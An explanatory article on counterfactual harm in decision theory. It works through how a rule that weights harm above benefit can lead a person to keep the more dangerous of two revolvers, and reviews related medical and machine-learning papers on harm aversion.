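# Counterfactual harm and the Russian roulette example: can a rule that avoids causing harm lower the chance of survival?

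## Potential outcomes and the rule that weighs harm more than benefit

A treatment causes counterfactual harm if a patient does worse with it than the same patient would have done without it. Some statisticians and economists propose that a doctor choosing between treatments should count such harm more heavily than an equal benefit, so that one death a new treatment causes outweighs one life it saves. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025), in *Russian roulette*, used an example with two revolvers to show that a person who follows this kind of rule can keep the option with the lower chance of survival.

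### Four kinds of people

Suppose a new treatment might replace the established treatment for a disease, the status quo, and the only outcomes are life and death. Each patient then has two potential outcomes, which are what would happen to them under the status quo and what would happen to them under the new treatment. The statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced the idea in 1923, and Donald Rubin revived it in 1974 as a general way of posing causal questions. A doctor sees only one of the two outcomes, because nobody can go back and try the old treatment on a patient who died after taking the new one.

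Each person has two potential outcomes, and each outcome is either life or death, so there are four kinds of people. The table divides 100 imaginary patients among them. The totals come from an example in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023), where 21% of patients recover without a treatment and 49% recover with it. The table treats recovery as survival, and the split within those totals is invented.

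| Kind of person | Under the status quo | Under the new option | Number in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live either way | Lives | Lives | 11 |
| Saved by the switch | Dies | Lives | 38 |
| Killed by the switch | Lives | Dies | 10 |
| Die either way | Dies | Dies | 41 |

The harm rate, H, is the share of people who would live under the status quo but die under the new option, here 10%. The benefit rate, B, is the share who would die under the status quo but live under the new option, here 38%. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (Liang and Wu, 2025) uses the term "treatment harm rate" for H, and *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) uses "fraction negatively affected". If a doctor knows only that a patient belongs to the group, H and B are also that patient's probabilities of harm and benefit.

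Write s0 for the survival rate under the status quo and s1 for the survival rate under the new option. The survivors under the status quo are the people who live either way plus the people whom the switch would kill, 11 + 10 = 21. The survivors under the new option are the people who live either way plus the people whom it saves, 11 + 38 = 49. Those who live either way appear in both sums, so they cancel when we subtract:

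s1 − s0 = B − H

In the table, 0.49 − 0.21 and 0.38 − 0.10 both equal 0.28. The equation holds for any numbers. In *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) trace it to a 1986 paper by Sander Greenland and James Robins.

### The rule

The harm weight, w, is the number of lives that must be saved to offset one death caused. The harm-weighted rule is to switch to the new option only if B is greater than w times H, where w is above 1.

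When w = 1, a death caused and a life saved count equally, and the condition becomes B > H. By the equation above, this is the same as s1 > s0, so a doctor who applies the rule picks the treatment with the better survival rate and doesn't need to know H or B. Dawid and Senn defend this standard rule and point out that no other rule using the same information about the patients would lead to more recoveries.

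With w above 1, H stays in. Put H + (s1 − s0) in place of B, and the condition for switching becomes:

s1 − s0 > (w − 1) × H

Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, derive essentially this condition, with a further term for the cost of treatment. The new option must improve survival by more than a threshold, which rises with the harm weight and the harm rate. In the table, the improvement is 28 percentage points. The threshold is 10 points at w = 2 and 20 at w = 3, so the doctor switches in both cases. At w = 4 it is 30, so the doctor stays with the treatment under which 79 patients in 100 die, although 51 would die under the new one.

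A weight much smaller than 4 can block the switch when the two survival rates are close. If the new option improves survival by one percentage point and H is 10%, any w of 1.1 or more blocks it. The rule is therefore most likely to conflict with maximizing survival when two treatments save different people but about the same number of them.

The rule can lower survival only by keeping people on their current treatment. It recommends a switch only when B exceeds w times H, and because w is above 1, B then also exceeds H, so the new treatment has better survival. The result therefore depends heavily on which treatment came first. Suppose the treatment with 49% survival were already in use and somebody proposed the one with 21%. Among the same patients, 10 in 100 would gain from the change and 38 would die of it, so a doctor with the same weight, w = 4, would keep the better treatment.

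### Why a trial does not reveal H

A doctor needs H to apply the rule with w above 1, but randomised trials, the usual source of medical evidence, do not supply it. A trial assigns people to the two treatments at random, which makes the two groups alike on average, so the share of survivors in each group is a fair estimate of s0 or s1. But each participant is in only one group, so the trial does not show whether the same person would have survived under the other treatment.

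Christy and Kowalski (2024), in *Starting Small*, reduce the difficulty to a trial with two people. One gets the new treatment, the other does not, and both live. This result has four possible explanations, because each person's survival has two. The treated person may have been saved by the treatment, or may have lived without it. The untreated person may have lived even with the treatment, or may have been killed by it.

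Adding participants makes the estimated totals of survivors and deaths more precise, but it does not remove the ambiguity. Each survivor in the new-treatment group either would have lived anyway or was saved by the treatment, and each person who died either would have died anyway or was killed by the treatment. The status quo group also contains a mixture of these types. The joint distribution of the potential outcomes, that is, how often each combination of the two occurs, remains unknown.

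Still, the two survival rates do put limits on H. Once we know them, a choice of H settles all four shares:

- killed by the switch: H
- live either way: s0 − H
- saved by the switch: H + s1 − s0
- die either way: 1 − s1 − H

No share can be negative. The first and third lines mean that H is at least 0 and at least s0 − s1. The second and fourth mean that H is at most s0 and at most 1 − s1. Together:

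max(0, s0 − s1) ≤ H ≤ min(s0, 1 − s1)

The upper limit holds because everyone whom the switch kills would survive under the status quo and die under the new option. Their number therefore cannot exceed either the number of survivors under the status quo or the number of deaths under the new option. Every value within the range gives four valid shares, so the survival rates alone cannot narrow it further. Statisticians call these limits Fréchet bounds. Liang and Wu credit Gadbury and colleagues (2004) with first deriving them for the harm rate in trials.

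Dawid and Senn calculate that for survival rates of 21% and 49%, H lies between 0 and 21%, and B between 28% and 49%. When H is 0, the new treatment kills nobody and saves 28 people in 100, while 21 live and 51 die under either treatment. When H is 21%, it kills 21 and saves 49, the other 30 die under either treatment, and nobody would live under both. A trial would produce the same results in both populations.

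Whether it matters that H is unknown depends on w. At w = 2 the hurdle is H itself, which is at most 21 points, so an improvement of 28 points clears it whatever the value of H. At w = 3 the hurdle is twice H and could be anywhere from 0 to 42 points. The doctor should then switch if H is below 14% and stay otherwise, but the trial data are not enough to determine whether H is below 14%.

The range can be very wide. Kallus gives the example of an online experiment in which half of all users click on a page in its old version and half click in its new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have made half the users start clicking and the other half stop. Kallus also proved that even unlimited data determine H only if, among people who are alike in everything measured, the outcome under at least one of the options is certain. If a disease always kills without treatment, for example,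 a new treatment cannot kill anyone who would have survived under the status quo.

Even without that, information about the patients can narrow the range. Suppose a blood test divides the 100 patients in the example into two groups of 50. In the first group, 20 survive under the status quo and 48 under the new option, so the switch can kill at most 2 of them. In the second group, one patient survives under each option, so the switch can kill at most 1. The upper limit on H falls from 21% to 3%, though the overall survival rates are unchanged.

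Researchers can also get a single figure for H by making an assumption about patients' outcomes. If they assume that nobody is ever harmed, H is 0. If they assume that the two potential outcomes are statistically independent, meaning that a patient's outcome under one treatment carries no information about their outcome under the other, H is s0 × (1 − s1), about 10.7% in the example. Liang and Wu object that such assumptions are untestable, so conclusions that rest on them are unreliable. However, Christy and Kowalski (2024), in *Counting Defiers*, found that the way a trial randomises its participants can make some values within the range more likely than others for the people in that trial, though they call the evidence weak.

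### Standard and counterfactual utility

The dispute over the harm-weighted rule is mostly about utility. A utility is a number for how good a result is. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Under expected utility theory, one should choose the option with the highest expected utility. This is the prevailing theory of how to choose rational means to one's ends, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). If life has a utility of 1 and death 0, the new treatment in the example has an expected utility of 0.49 and the status quo 0.21.

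That scoring is what *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) calls a standard utility, which depends only on the option taken and the outcome that follows. A counterfactual utility also depends on what would have happened under the options not taken. Suppose two patients take the new treatment and die. Under the status quo, the first would also have died, but the second would have lived. A standard utility must give both cases the same score because the treatment and the outcome are the same, whereas a counterfactual utility can score the second case as worse.

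In this scheme, the harm-weighted rule scores the switch, relative to staying, at +1 for each person it saves, −w for each person it kills and 0 for everyone else. The rule is to switch when the expected score, B − wH, is positive. Only the ratio between the scores for saving and killing matters. Mikhaeil uses +1 and −2 in *The Application Matters* (2026), and Gelman and Mikhaeil use +0.5 and −1. Both pairs are equivalent to w = 2.

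No standard utility can reproduce this rule's decisions for every population. The expected value of a standard utility depends only on s0 and s1, whereas B − wH changes with H even when both survival rates are fixed. At w = 3, the rule gives opposite decisions for the two extreme populations described above, although both have the same 21% and 49% survival rates. At w = 1, the difference disappears because B − H is the gain in survival. A rule can therefore score people by their potential outcomes and still maximise survival, and the conflict here comes from the extra weight on harm.

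Bordley (2009), in *The Hippocratic Oath, Effect Size, and Utility Theory*, suggested that a physician choose the treatment with the greatest chance of leaving the patient no worse off than an untreated patient would be. That criterion contains no w, but Ben-Michael and colleagues cite the article for the idea that a doctor may count harming a patient with a new drug as worse than failing to save one by withholding it. Their own version assigns separate values to the gain from a useful treatment and the loss from a harmful one, and w is the loss divided by the gain. They present it as a reading of the medical maxim "do no harm". Christy and Kowalski wanted a utility that puts safety ahead of efficacy, and they gave a life saved half the weight of a death caused. Gelman and Mikhaeil adopted that weighting, w = 2, in their Russian roulette example.

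## Two revolvers: how the rule keeps the more dangerous gun

In Russian roulette, a player spins the cylinder of a revolver with one bullet in it and pulls the trigger. Gelman and Mikhaeil offer the player a choice of two revolvers, each with one bullet. The status quo has six chambers and kills with probability 1/6. The alternative has seven chambers and kills with probability 1/7. The only outcomes are life and death, and switching carries no penalty. Switching raises the chance of survival from 5/6 (83.3%) to 6/7 (85.7%), a gain of 1/42.

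The player also needs H and B to apply the harm-weighted rule, and the two survival rates do not determine them. Gelman and Mikhaeil assume that the two guns' outcomes are independent, as if each cylinder were spun separately. The share of each kind of player is then a product of two probabilities.

| Kind of player | Calculation | Number in 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Live with either gun | 5/6 × 6/7 | 30 |
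| Saved by the switch | 1/6 × 6/7 | 6 |
| Killed by the switch | 5/6 × 1/7 | 5 |
| Die with either gun | 1/6 × 1/7 | 1 |

So B is 6/42 and H is 5/42. Among 42 players, seven die with the six-chamber gun and six die with the seven-chamber gun.

With scores of 0.5 for a life saved and −1 for a death caused, which make w = 2, the expected score for switching is:

0.5 × 6/42 − 1 × 5/42 = −2/42 = −1/21

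Switching to the safer gun changes the result for 11 players in 42, saving six and killing five, for a net gain of one life. At w = 2, the five deaths count as much as ten lives saved, so the score is negative and a player who follows the rule stays with the six-chamber gun.

Koch and colleagues write the score in another form. Staying earns one point if only the six-chamber gun would leave the player alive, and switching earns half a point if only the seven-chamber gun would. Staying is worth 5/42 and switching 3/42, so switching minus staying is again −1/21. This version penalizes no outcome, but the player values being saved by staying twice as much as being saved by switching.

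Gelman and Mikhaeil write that the result "makes no sense", since anyone would want the risk of death to fall from 1/6 to 1/7. This is an appeal to intuition, though a strong one when only survival is at stake. In a blog post that appears with *Survey Statistics* (2026), Gelman later conceded that such utilities can make sense as psychology, because people do feel regret. He objects to using them as a standard for how institutions ought to decide. Koch and colleagues accept Gelman and Mikhaeil's verdict on the revolvers but reply that the same numbers can be reasonable in another setting, such as a bail hearing.

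The example first appeared in a December 2024 preprint, and Gelman and Mikhaeil published the final version in *Biometrika* in 2025. They use the example to argue that anyone who wants to give harm extra weight should adopt stochastic potential outcomes, in which a player's outcome with each gun is a probability of survival rather than fixed as life or death.

### How much safer the new gun must be

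The numbers 6 and 7 are not special. When the outcomes are independent, B is (1 − s0) × s1 and H is s0 × (1 − s1), so the condition B > wH becomes:

(1 − s0) × s1 > w × s0 × (1 − s1)

Divide both sides by (1 − s0) × (1 − s1):

s1 / (1 − s1) > w × s0 / (1 − s0)

Each fraction is the odds of survival, the chance of living divided by the chance of dying. When the outcomes are independent, the player switches only if the new option multiplies these odds by more than w. A revolver with one bullet has one fatal chamber, so the odds are 5 with six chambers and 6 with seven, and switching multiplies them by 1.2. Any harm weight of 1.2 or more therefore keeps the player with the six-chamber gun, and the example's weight of 2 is well above this threshold.

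The next table keeps w at 2 and varies the gun on offer.

| Chambers in the new gun | Chance of death | Odds multiplied by | Gain in survival (percentage points) | Decision at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14.3% | 1.2 | 2.4 | Stay |
| 8 | 12.5% | 1.4 | 4.2 | Stay |
| 9 | 11.1% | 1.6 | 5.6 | Stay |
| 10 | 10.0% | 1.8 | 6.7 | Stay |
| 11 | 9.1% | 2.0 | 7.6 | Indifferent |
| 12 | 8.3% | 2.2 | 8.3 | Switch |

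The player's refusal of the ten-chamber gun is more striking than the refusal of the seven-chamber gun. Among 60 players, ten die with the six-chamber gun and six die with the ten-chamber gun. Switching would save nine players and kill five who would otherwise have lived. Because nine is less than twice five, the player keeps the six-chamber gun and gives up 6.7 percentage points in the chance of survival. At w = 5, the player would switch only if the new gun had at least 27 chambers. The rule allows a switch to an unloaded gun at any weight, because that gun cannot kill anyone.

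The general threshold for a gain in survival, (w − 1) × H, gives the same decisions, and it equals H when w = 2. For the seven-chamber gun, the gain is 2.4 percentage points, far below H at 11.9. For the ten-chamber gun, the gain is 6.7 points, still below H at 8.3. A safer gun raises the gain and lowers the threshold, since it kills fewer of the people who would have lived with the old one.

The rule can lower the chance of survival by only a limited amount. A switch cannot both save and kill the same person, so the fraction it saves, B, and the fraction it kills, H, add up to at most 1. A player who stays has B no greater than wH. The gain the player gives up, B − H, is therefore at most (w − 1)/(w + 1), which is one third at w = 2. It reaches one third when one third of people would survive only under the status quo and the other two thirds only under the new option. If the outcomes are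 independent, the maximum is lower, at (√w − 1)/(√w + 1). For w = 2 that is about 17 percentage points, when switching would raise survival from 41.4% to 58.6%.

When deaths are rare, the loss is smaller for each person, but the required improvement is still proportionally large. Suppose an established drug kills one patient in 1,000 and a new drug kills one in 1,500. The odds of survival rise from 999 to 1,499, a factor of 1.5. A doctor who assumes independence and uses w = 2 keeps the old drug. Among a million patients, about 1,000 then die, compared with about 667 if they had taken the new drug.

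Koch and colleagues point out that a decision-maker who uses a standard utility, and so ignores counterfactuals, will also keep the six-chamber gun if switching has a large enough drawback. Here the drawback would have to outweigh 1/42 of the value of a life. But somebody who claims such a drawback can say what it is, perhaps an expense or a painful operation, and compare it directly with the gain in survival. The threshold in the harm-weighted rule instead depends on H, which for the two guns depends on an assumption about a shot that the player never fires.

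### One draw for both guns

Suppose a machine replaces the two spins with a single random number from 1 to 42. The six-chamber gun fires on 1 to 7, one sixth of the total. The seven-chamber gun fires on some set of six numbers, one seventh of the total. Each gun is as dangerous as before, but the machine's designer can choose how many fatal numbers the two guns share.

| Fatal numbers, six-chamber gun | Fatal numbers, seven-chamber gun | B | H | Score for switching |
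|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 1 to 6 | 1/42 | 0 | +1/84 |
| 1 to 7 | 3 to 8 | 2/42 | 1/42 | 0 |
| 1 to 7 | 7 to 12 | 6/42 | 5/42 | −1/21 |
| 1 to 7 | 8 to 13 | 7/42 | 6/42 | −5/84 |

If the new seven-chamber gun fires on 1 to 6, every number that is fatal with it is also fatal with the old six-chamber gun. The guns differ only on the number 7, which is fatal with the old gun but not with the new one. The switch therefore harms nobody, and the player accepts it at any harm weight. If the new gun fires on 8 to 13, no number is fatal with both guns. The switch then saves all seven players who would have died but kills six others, and the score falls to its lowest possible value. If the new gun fires on 7 to 12, one number is fatal with both guns, and the shares match those that Gelman and Mikhaeil obtain from independence.

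The gain in survival is always 1/42, so B exceeds H by 1/42 in every row. The score, 0.5B − H, is therefore 1/84 − H/2, which is positive only when H is below 1/42. With survival rates of 5/6 and 6/7, H can be anywhere from 0 to 6/42, so the player stays for most of that range.

If the machine's numbers were hidden, we could not work out the overlap from past games, just as we cannot work out H from a trial. A player who only wants to survive does not need to know the overlap and switches in all four cases.

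A cautious player might use an approach described by Koch and colleagues, which is to find all the joint distributions that fit the observed survival rates and judge by the least favourable one. The score for switching is then −5/84, so the player stays. At w = 2, this player would accept a new gun only if it had at least 13 chambers. The minimum is 12 under independence and seven under a single draw with the greatest possible overlap. For these guns, independence is therefore close to the most pessimistic assumption.

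An older game shows the same dependence more plainly. In an exchange on Gelman's blog, *a counterexample to the potential outcomes model for causal inference* (2021), a correspondent, Vickers, imagined that everybody tosses two coins and dies if either lands heads. Taking one coin away lowers the risk of death from 75% to 50%. Vickers wanted to show that a treatment can change a probability even if people aren't fixed as responders or non-responders. Gelman replied that it seemed possible to define the potential outcomes anyway.

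The harm-weighted rule gives no definite answer about removing a coin until we know how the outcome with one coin relates to the outcome with two. If the remaining coin would land the same way whether or not the other coin was there, removing a coin can only help. H is 0, B is 25%, and the player accepts at any weight. If the player instead tosses the remaining coin afresh, the two outcomes are independent. H is then 25% × 50% = 12.5%, and B is 75% × 50% = 37.5%. The odds of survival rise by a factor of 3, so a player with w = 4 refuses to give up a coin, although doing so would double the chance of survival.

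Gelman and Mikhaeil use a money example to show how a utility can assign different values to options with the same chances of every final result. One lottery pays $100 with probability 0.6. Another pays $100 with probability 0.5, and otherwise gives the holder a second lottery that pays $100 with probability 0.2. Both pay out 60% of the time. Suppose a person sets the utility of $100 at 1 and takes 10% off the value of any lottery because uncertainty is unpleasant. The single lottery is then worth 0.54 and the two-stage lottery 0.531, because the person makes the deduction twice on one of its branches. Gelman and Mikhaeil say this shows that the utility violates the axioms of classical decision theory, not that it is wrong. They recommend working through simple cases to find out where such a rule is suitable.

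### Whether independence is the right assumption

The player fires only one gun, and H concerns what would have happened with the other. Independence looks natural with two real revolvers because they have separate cylinders and spins, but those make the results unrelated in the case where the player fires both guns.

*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) gives a reason to extend independence to the unfired gun. Suppose a causal model includes every cause of the outcome and still leaves the outcome to chance. If a player spins the six-chamber gun and survives, we learn nothing about how a spin of the seven-chamber gun would have come out, because the model already includes every common cause. The unfired gun therefore still has a 1/7 chance of killing, and H is 5/6 × 1/7, or 5/42, as in the example.

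Beckers cites the roulette example in support of this approach. He observes that Gelman and Mikhaeil treat the outcomes as independent whether each player's fate with each gun is already fixed and the probabilities express ignorance, or the spin is truly unpredictable. Beckers also finds the independence assumption in articles published in 2000 by Dawid and by Robins and Greenland. In the dominant theory of counterfactuals, developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, by contrast, one joint distribution is the true one, but the data often cannot identify it.

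However, Beckers presents independence as a "formal tool" for making the outcomes of the options not taken irrelevant, not as a fact about unfired guns. On this view, only the outcome of the option taken corresponds to a real event, and the others are artefacts of the mathematical representation. This defence fits awkwardly with the harm-weighted rule. Under that rule, a player refuses the safer gun because of the five people in 42 whom the switch would kill. If Beckers is right, that number comes from a convention meant to stop unrealised outcomes from mattering.

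The argument also applies only narrowly, because it requires a model with no missing causes, and Beckers acknowledges that such models are hard to find in practice. The clearest examples are systems that people have built, such as computer programs. A revolver is simple enough to model this way, but a patient usually isn't, because age, frailty or an undiagnosed illness can affect survival under both treatments. Koch and colleagues call the independence assumption restrictive in many applications.

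A hidden difference between patients can change the decision even when the survival rates stay at 5/6 and 6/7. Suppose all the deaths under either treatment occur in a frail fifth of the population, of whom 5/6 die under the status quo and 5/7 under the new treatment. The overall death rates are then still 1/6 and 1/7. If the outcomes are independent among the frail patients, the switch kills 1/5 × 1/6 × 5/7 = 1/42 of the population and saves 1/5 × 5/6 × 2/7 = 2/42. H falls from 5/42 to 1/42, and a doctor with w = 2 is indifferent. If the deaths were concentrated in a still smaller group, the doctor would switch. In medicine, people who would die under one treatment are often more likely than others to die under the alternative. The independent calculation will therefore tend to overstate H and make the rule look more resistant to change than it would be with full knowledge of the patients.

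### Which gun comes first

A defender of the rule can therefore dispute −1/21 as a guide to medical cases. But for two separately spun revolvers, the calculation is sound if the player accepts independence and a weight of 2, and it leads the player to turn down a better chance of survival. It also makes the decision depend on which gun counts as the status quo, even though that has no effect on anybody's risk.

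Suppose the player already has the seven-chamber gun and somebody offers the six-chamber one. This switch would save the people the first switch would have killed, so B is 5/42, and kill the people the first would have saved, so H is 6/42. The score is 0.5 × 5/42 − 6/42 = −1/12, so the player again keeps the current gun. Two people with the same values and the same information can therefore hold different guns, and neither will trade for the other's. Gelman and Mikhaeil state that the asymmetry in this utility is meant to favour the status quo, so the rule is behaving as intended. If neither gun is in use yet, the rule gives no recommendation until somebody names one as the starting point.

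A preference for the status quo does not by itself expose the player to a money pump, a series of trades that returns an agent to its starting point with less money. With only these two guns, the player never trades. More generally, when w is above 1, B cannot exceed wH for both a trade and its reverse, so the player will never willingly swap one option for another and then swap back.

Once a third gun is available, the player who starts with the more dangerous gun can still end up with the safer one. Suppose one player holds the six-chamber gun and another the seven-chamber gun, both with w = 2 and independent outcomes, and each is offered a gun with 12 chambers. For the player with six chambers, switching would raise the odds of survival from 5 to 11, a factor of 2.2, so this player switches and faces a 1/12 chance of death. For the player with seven chambers, the odds would rise from 6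 to 11, a factor of about 1.8, so this player refuses and keeps a 1/7 chance of death.

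## Two treatments with equal survival: why anyone would count harm separately

Counting harm separately can lead a roulette player to choose the more dangerous gun, but its appeal is easier to see when both options offer the same chance of survival. *Counterfactual harm*, by Richens, Beard and Thompson, begins with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A doctor can choose between two treatments. The gentle treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. The harsh treatment cures 80% and kills the other 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive.

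The table compares each treatment with no treatment in 100 patients, assuming that the harsh treatment's fatal reaction is independent of whether the patient would have recovered untreated.

| Kind of person | Gentle treatment | Harsh treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Live either way | 50 | 40 |
| Saved by the treatment | 30 | 40 |
| Killed by the treatment | 0 | 10 |
| Die either way | 20 | 10 |

Richens and colleagues write that doctors systematically favour the gentle treatment because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it. They cite no study of doctors' choices, but Beckers, Chockler and Halpern accept the claim in *Quantifying Harm* (2022) and agree that the difference in harm explains the preference.

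A doctor who counts only survivors has no reason to prefer either treatment. A doctor who scores each treatment by B − wH, with no treatment as the status quo, gives the gentle one 0.3 at any harm weight w. The harsh one gets 0.4 − 0.1w, which is 0.2 at w = 2. Any weight above 1 puts the gentle treatment ahead, so we cannot infer from the example how large w should be, or even that it should be above 1. A doctor who maximised survival and used H only to break ties would also choose the gentle treatment, and would never accept a lower chance of survival to avoid harm.

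The preference also depends on knowing how the treatments work, since the survival rates alone are consistent with any H from 0 to 20%. If the harsh treatment's reaction affected only people who would have died of the disease, its H would be 0 and the doctor would have no reason to avoid it.

### Harm as a comparison with a default

Richens and colleagues take their definition from philosophy, where the counterfactual comparative account is the most widely accepted view of harm. On this account, an action harms a person overall if and only if that person would have been better off had nobody performed it. They turn this into a quantity by choosing a default action and comparing utilities:

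- harm = the average of max(0, utility under the default − utility under the action)
- benefit = the average of max(0, utility under the action − utility under the default)

The maximum keeps gains and losses separate, so one patient's benefit cannot cancel another's harm. If life is worth 1 and death 0, expected harm is H and expected benefit is B. The paper's first theorem is that an action's expected utility equals the default's plus expected benefit minus expected harm. This extends the equation s1 − s0 = B − H to outcomes other than life and death.

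An agent can then maximise expected utility minus λ times expected harm, where λ is the agent's "harm aversion". This produces the harm-weighted score with w = 1 + λ, so λ = 0 is ordinary utility maximisation and λ = 1 gives a harm weight of 2.

Richens and colleagues allow defaults other than inaction, suggesting a placebo for judging a medicine and standard clinical policy for judging negligence. In their example the default is "no treatment", and the result depends on that choice. Suppose hospitals already use the harsh treatment and a doctor takes it as the default. If the two treatments' outcomes are independent, 16 patients in 100 would survive only with the gentle treatment and 16 only with the harsh one. At w = 2, switching to the gentle treatment scores 0.16 − 0.32 = −0.16, so a doctor following the rule keeps the harsh one. The rule matches the preference Richens and colleagues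 attribute to doctors only if the default remains "no treatment" even after a treatment has become routine.

### What an agent that ignores counterfactuals can get wrong

The 2022 machine-learning paper by Richens and colleagues is mainly about software that makes decisions for people. Such software usually maximises what they call a factual objective, a score that depends on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. They call an action strictly harmful if another action has at least as high an expected utility and causes less expected harm. The harsh treatment is strictly harmful because the gentle one saves as many people and harms none.

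Their fourth theorem concerns a default action and two others, where no action's worst result matches or beats another's best. For any factual objective, there is then some change in how actions produce outcomes after which maximising that objective can lead to a strictly harmful action, even if the agent retrains.

For example, a white pill might work like the gentle treatment and a blue pill like the harsh one in one population, with the effects swapped in another. Both pills leave 80% of patients alive in both populations, so any score based only on which pill was given and whether the patient survived must rank the pills the same way in both. An agent that favours the white pill is right in the first population and strictly harmful in the second.

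The theorem proves that some distributional shift leads algorithms that cannot reason counterfactually to pursue harmful policies. It does not prove that every shift, or a likely one, has this effect, although the abstract puts the result more strongly, describing such algorithms as "guaranteed to pursue harmful policies following distributional shifts". An agent that does reason counterfactually cannot detect the swapped pills from survival data either. It avoids the mistake only if somebody supplies the correct causal model, which Richens and colleagues assume in their proofs. The theorem also does not justify accepting more deaths to avoid harm. When survival is all that matters, an agent that maximises survival and uses H to break ties never takes a strictly harmful action.

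A second example shows how harm aversion differs from risk aversion. Alice has invested $80, with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any number up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 to her return, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An agent that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20. A risk-averse agent that deducts a penalty for variance never makes the trade, however large the penalty. A harm-averse agent that measures harm against leaving the investment alone makes the trade if its aversion is strong enough.

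Richens and colleagues conclude that risk aversion cannot distinguish losses the assistant causes from losses the market would have caused anyway. That is correct, but the risk-averse agent rejects the trade only because it prefers other available options. If the only choices were to make the trade or leave the investment alone, all three agents would make the trade.

### A lower dose of an antipsychotic drug

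Richens and colleagues also tested harm aversion on choosing a daily dose of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a statistical model from a meta-analysis of randomised trials, which predicts how much a given dose reduces a patient's symptoms. They defined harm as any worsening compared with a dose of zero. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, a harm weight of 101, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg.

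They found that lowering the dose somewhat from 19.3 mg could halve expected harm with a 0.2% loss of effect, and that a larger reduction could cut harm by 90% with a 2% loss. The abstract describes the lower doses as less harmful "without sacrificing efficacy", which is slightly too strong, though a 2% loss is small.

The expected harm was also tiny. With the model's parameters, a dose of 19.3 mg improves symptoms by about 10.4 points on the rating scale, and the expected harm is about 0.005 points, so a weight of 101 on harm changes the dose by only 2 mg. The harm figure depends on the model's assumption that the same random disturbance affects a patient at every dose, which no trial can check.

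Reducing harm here sacrifices little benefit because the dose can vary continuously. Near the most effective dose, the benefit curve is almost flat while harm is still rising steeply, so a slightly lower dose reduces harm more than it reduces benefit. A doctor who must choose between two separate treatments can't make this kind of small adjustment.

### The price in survival

Suppose the gentle treatment still harms nobody but has a cure rate c below 60%. Half of the patients it doesn't cure recover anyway, so survival is 50% + c/2 and the score is c/2. The harsh treatment still scores 0.4 − 0.1w. The doctor prefers the gentle treatment as long as its score is higher.

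| Harm weight w | Score of the harsh treatment | Gentle cure rate at which the scores tie | Gentle survival at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 60% | 80% |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 40% | 70% |
| 3 | 0.10 | 20% | 60% |
| 4 | 0 | 0% | 50% |

At w = 2, the doctor prefers the gentle treatment as long as its cure rate is above 40%. At 40%, survival is 70%, compared with 80% under the harsh treatment. The harsh treatment then saves 20 more people in 100 than the gentle one, but kills 10 who would have lived untreated. The two treatments tie, although 10 more people in 100 would survive under the harsh one. If the gentle treatment cured 41%, the doctor would choose it, and 295 of 1,000 patients would die instead of 200.

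When there were only two options, the rule could lower survival only by keeping people on the status quo, but with two new treatments it can also move people to the less effective one. The loss in survival can be as large as (w − 1) × H, where H is the harsh treatment's harm rate. The 10-point loss at w = 2 therefore depends on the independence assumption. If the fatal reaction occurred only in people who would have recovered untreated, H would be 20%, and the doctor would prefer the gentle treatment as long as its survival rate was above 60%.

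When w is above 4, the doctor would rather leave patients untreated than give them the harsh treatment, even though it raises survival from 50% to 80%. The dose experiment used weights of 11 and 101, and Richens and colleagues justify large values by the high ratio of benefit to harm that medicine requires. They applied those weights to symptoms, not deaths, but either weight would lead the doctor in the opening example to withhold the harsh treatment.

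Sarvet and Stensrud write that if policy-makers optimise counterfactual utilities, "in general, more people will die". They anticipate the reply that not all deaths count equally, but object that patients can almost never learn how they would have fared under the other treatment.

### Recording the cause of death

Perhaps a doctor can prefer the gentle treatment without using counterfactuals. Patients who die after the gentle treatment die of the disease, while those who die after the harsh one die of a reaction to the treatment. A post-mortem could often distinguish the two. The doctor could score survival as 1, death from the disease as 0 and death from the treatment as −0.5. This is a standard utility, because the cause of death is part of the outcome. The gentle treatment scores 0.8, and the harsh one scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7.

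A doctor with this utility prefers the gentle treatment until its survival rate falls to 70%, the same threshold as at w = 2. So a standard utility can reproduce both the preference for the gentle treatment and the lower survival that results. Lives are lost because the doctor values something besides survival, whether or not the doctor uses counterfactuals to measure it.

Richens and colleagues consider a simpler version of this reply, in which the agent scores a death after the harsh treatment as worse than a death after the gentle one. They reject it using their fourth theorem. If the white and blue pills swap effects, an extra penalty for deaths after the blue pill applies to the wrong pill. Recording the cause of death avoids this problem because the penalty then applies to deaths from the reaction, whichever pill causes it.

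But cause of death differs from counterfactual harm. The harsh treatment kills 20 patients in 100, of whom only 10 would have lived untreated. The cause-of-death utility penalises all 20 deaths, while the harm-weighted rule gives extra weight to those 10. A post-mortem cannot identify those 10 patients, so recorded causes of death are not enough to reproduce the rule's decisions in every population.

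The two approaches give different results if the disease kills everyone who goes untreated. If the gentle treatment now cures 80% of patients and does nothing for the rest, survival is again 80% with either treatment. The harsh treatment cannot kill anyone who would have lived untreated, so its H is 0 and the harm-weighted rule gives the two treatments equal scores at any weight. The cause-of-death utility still scores the gentle one higher.

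Richens and colleagues explain the doctors' preference partly by saying that the deaths have different causes, "doctor or disease". That reason applies to every fatal reaction, including those in patients who would have died anyway, so it supports the cause-of-death utility better than it supports H. For more complicated cases, they allow a measure of harm that follows particular causal paths, but their treatment example uses the simple comparison with no treatment.

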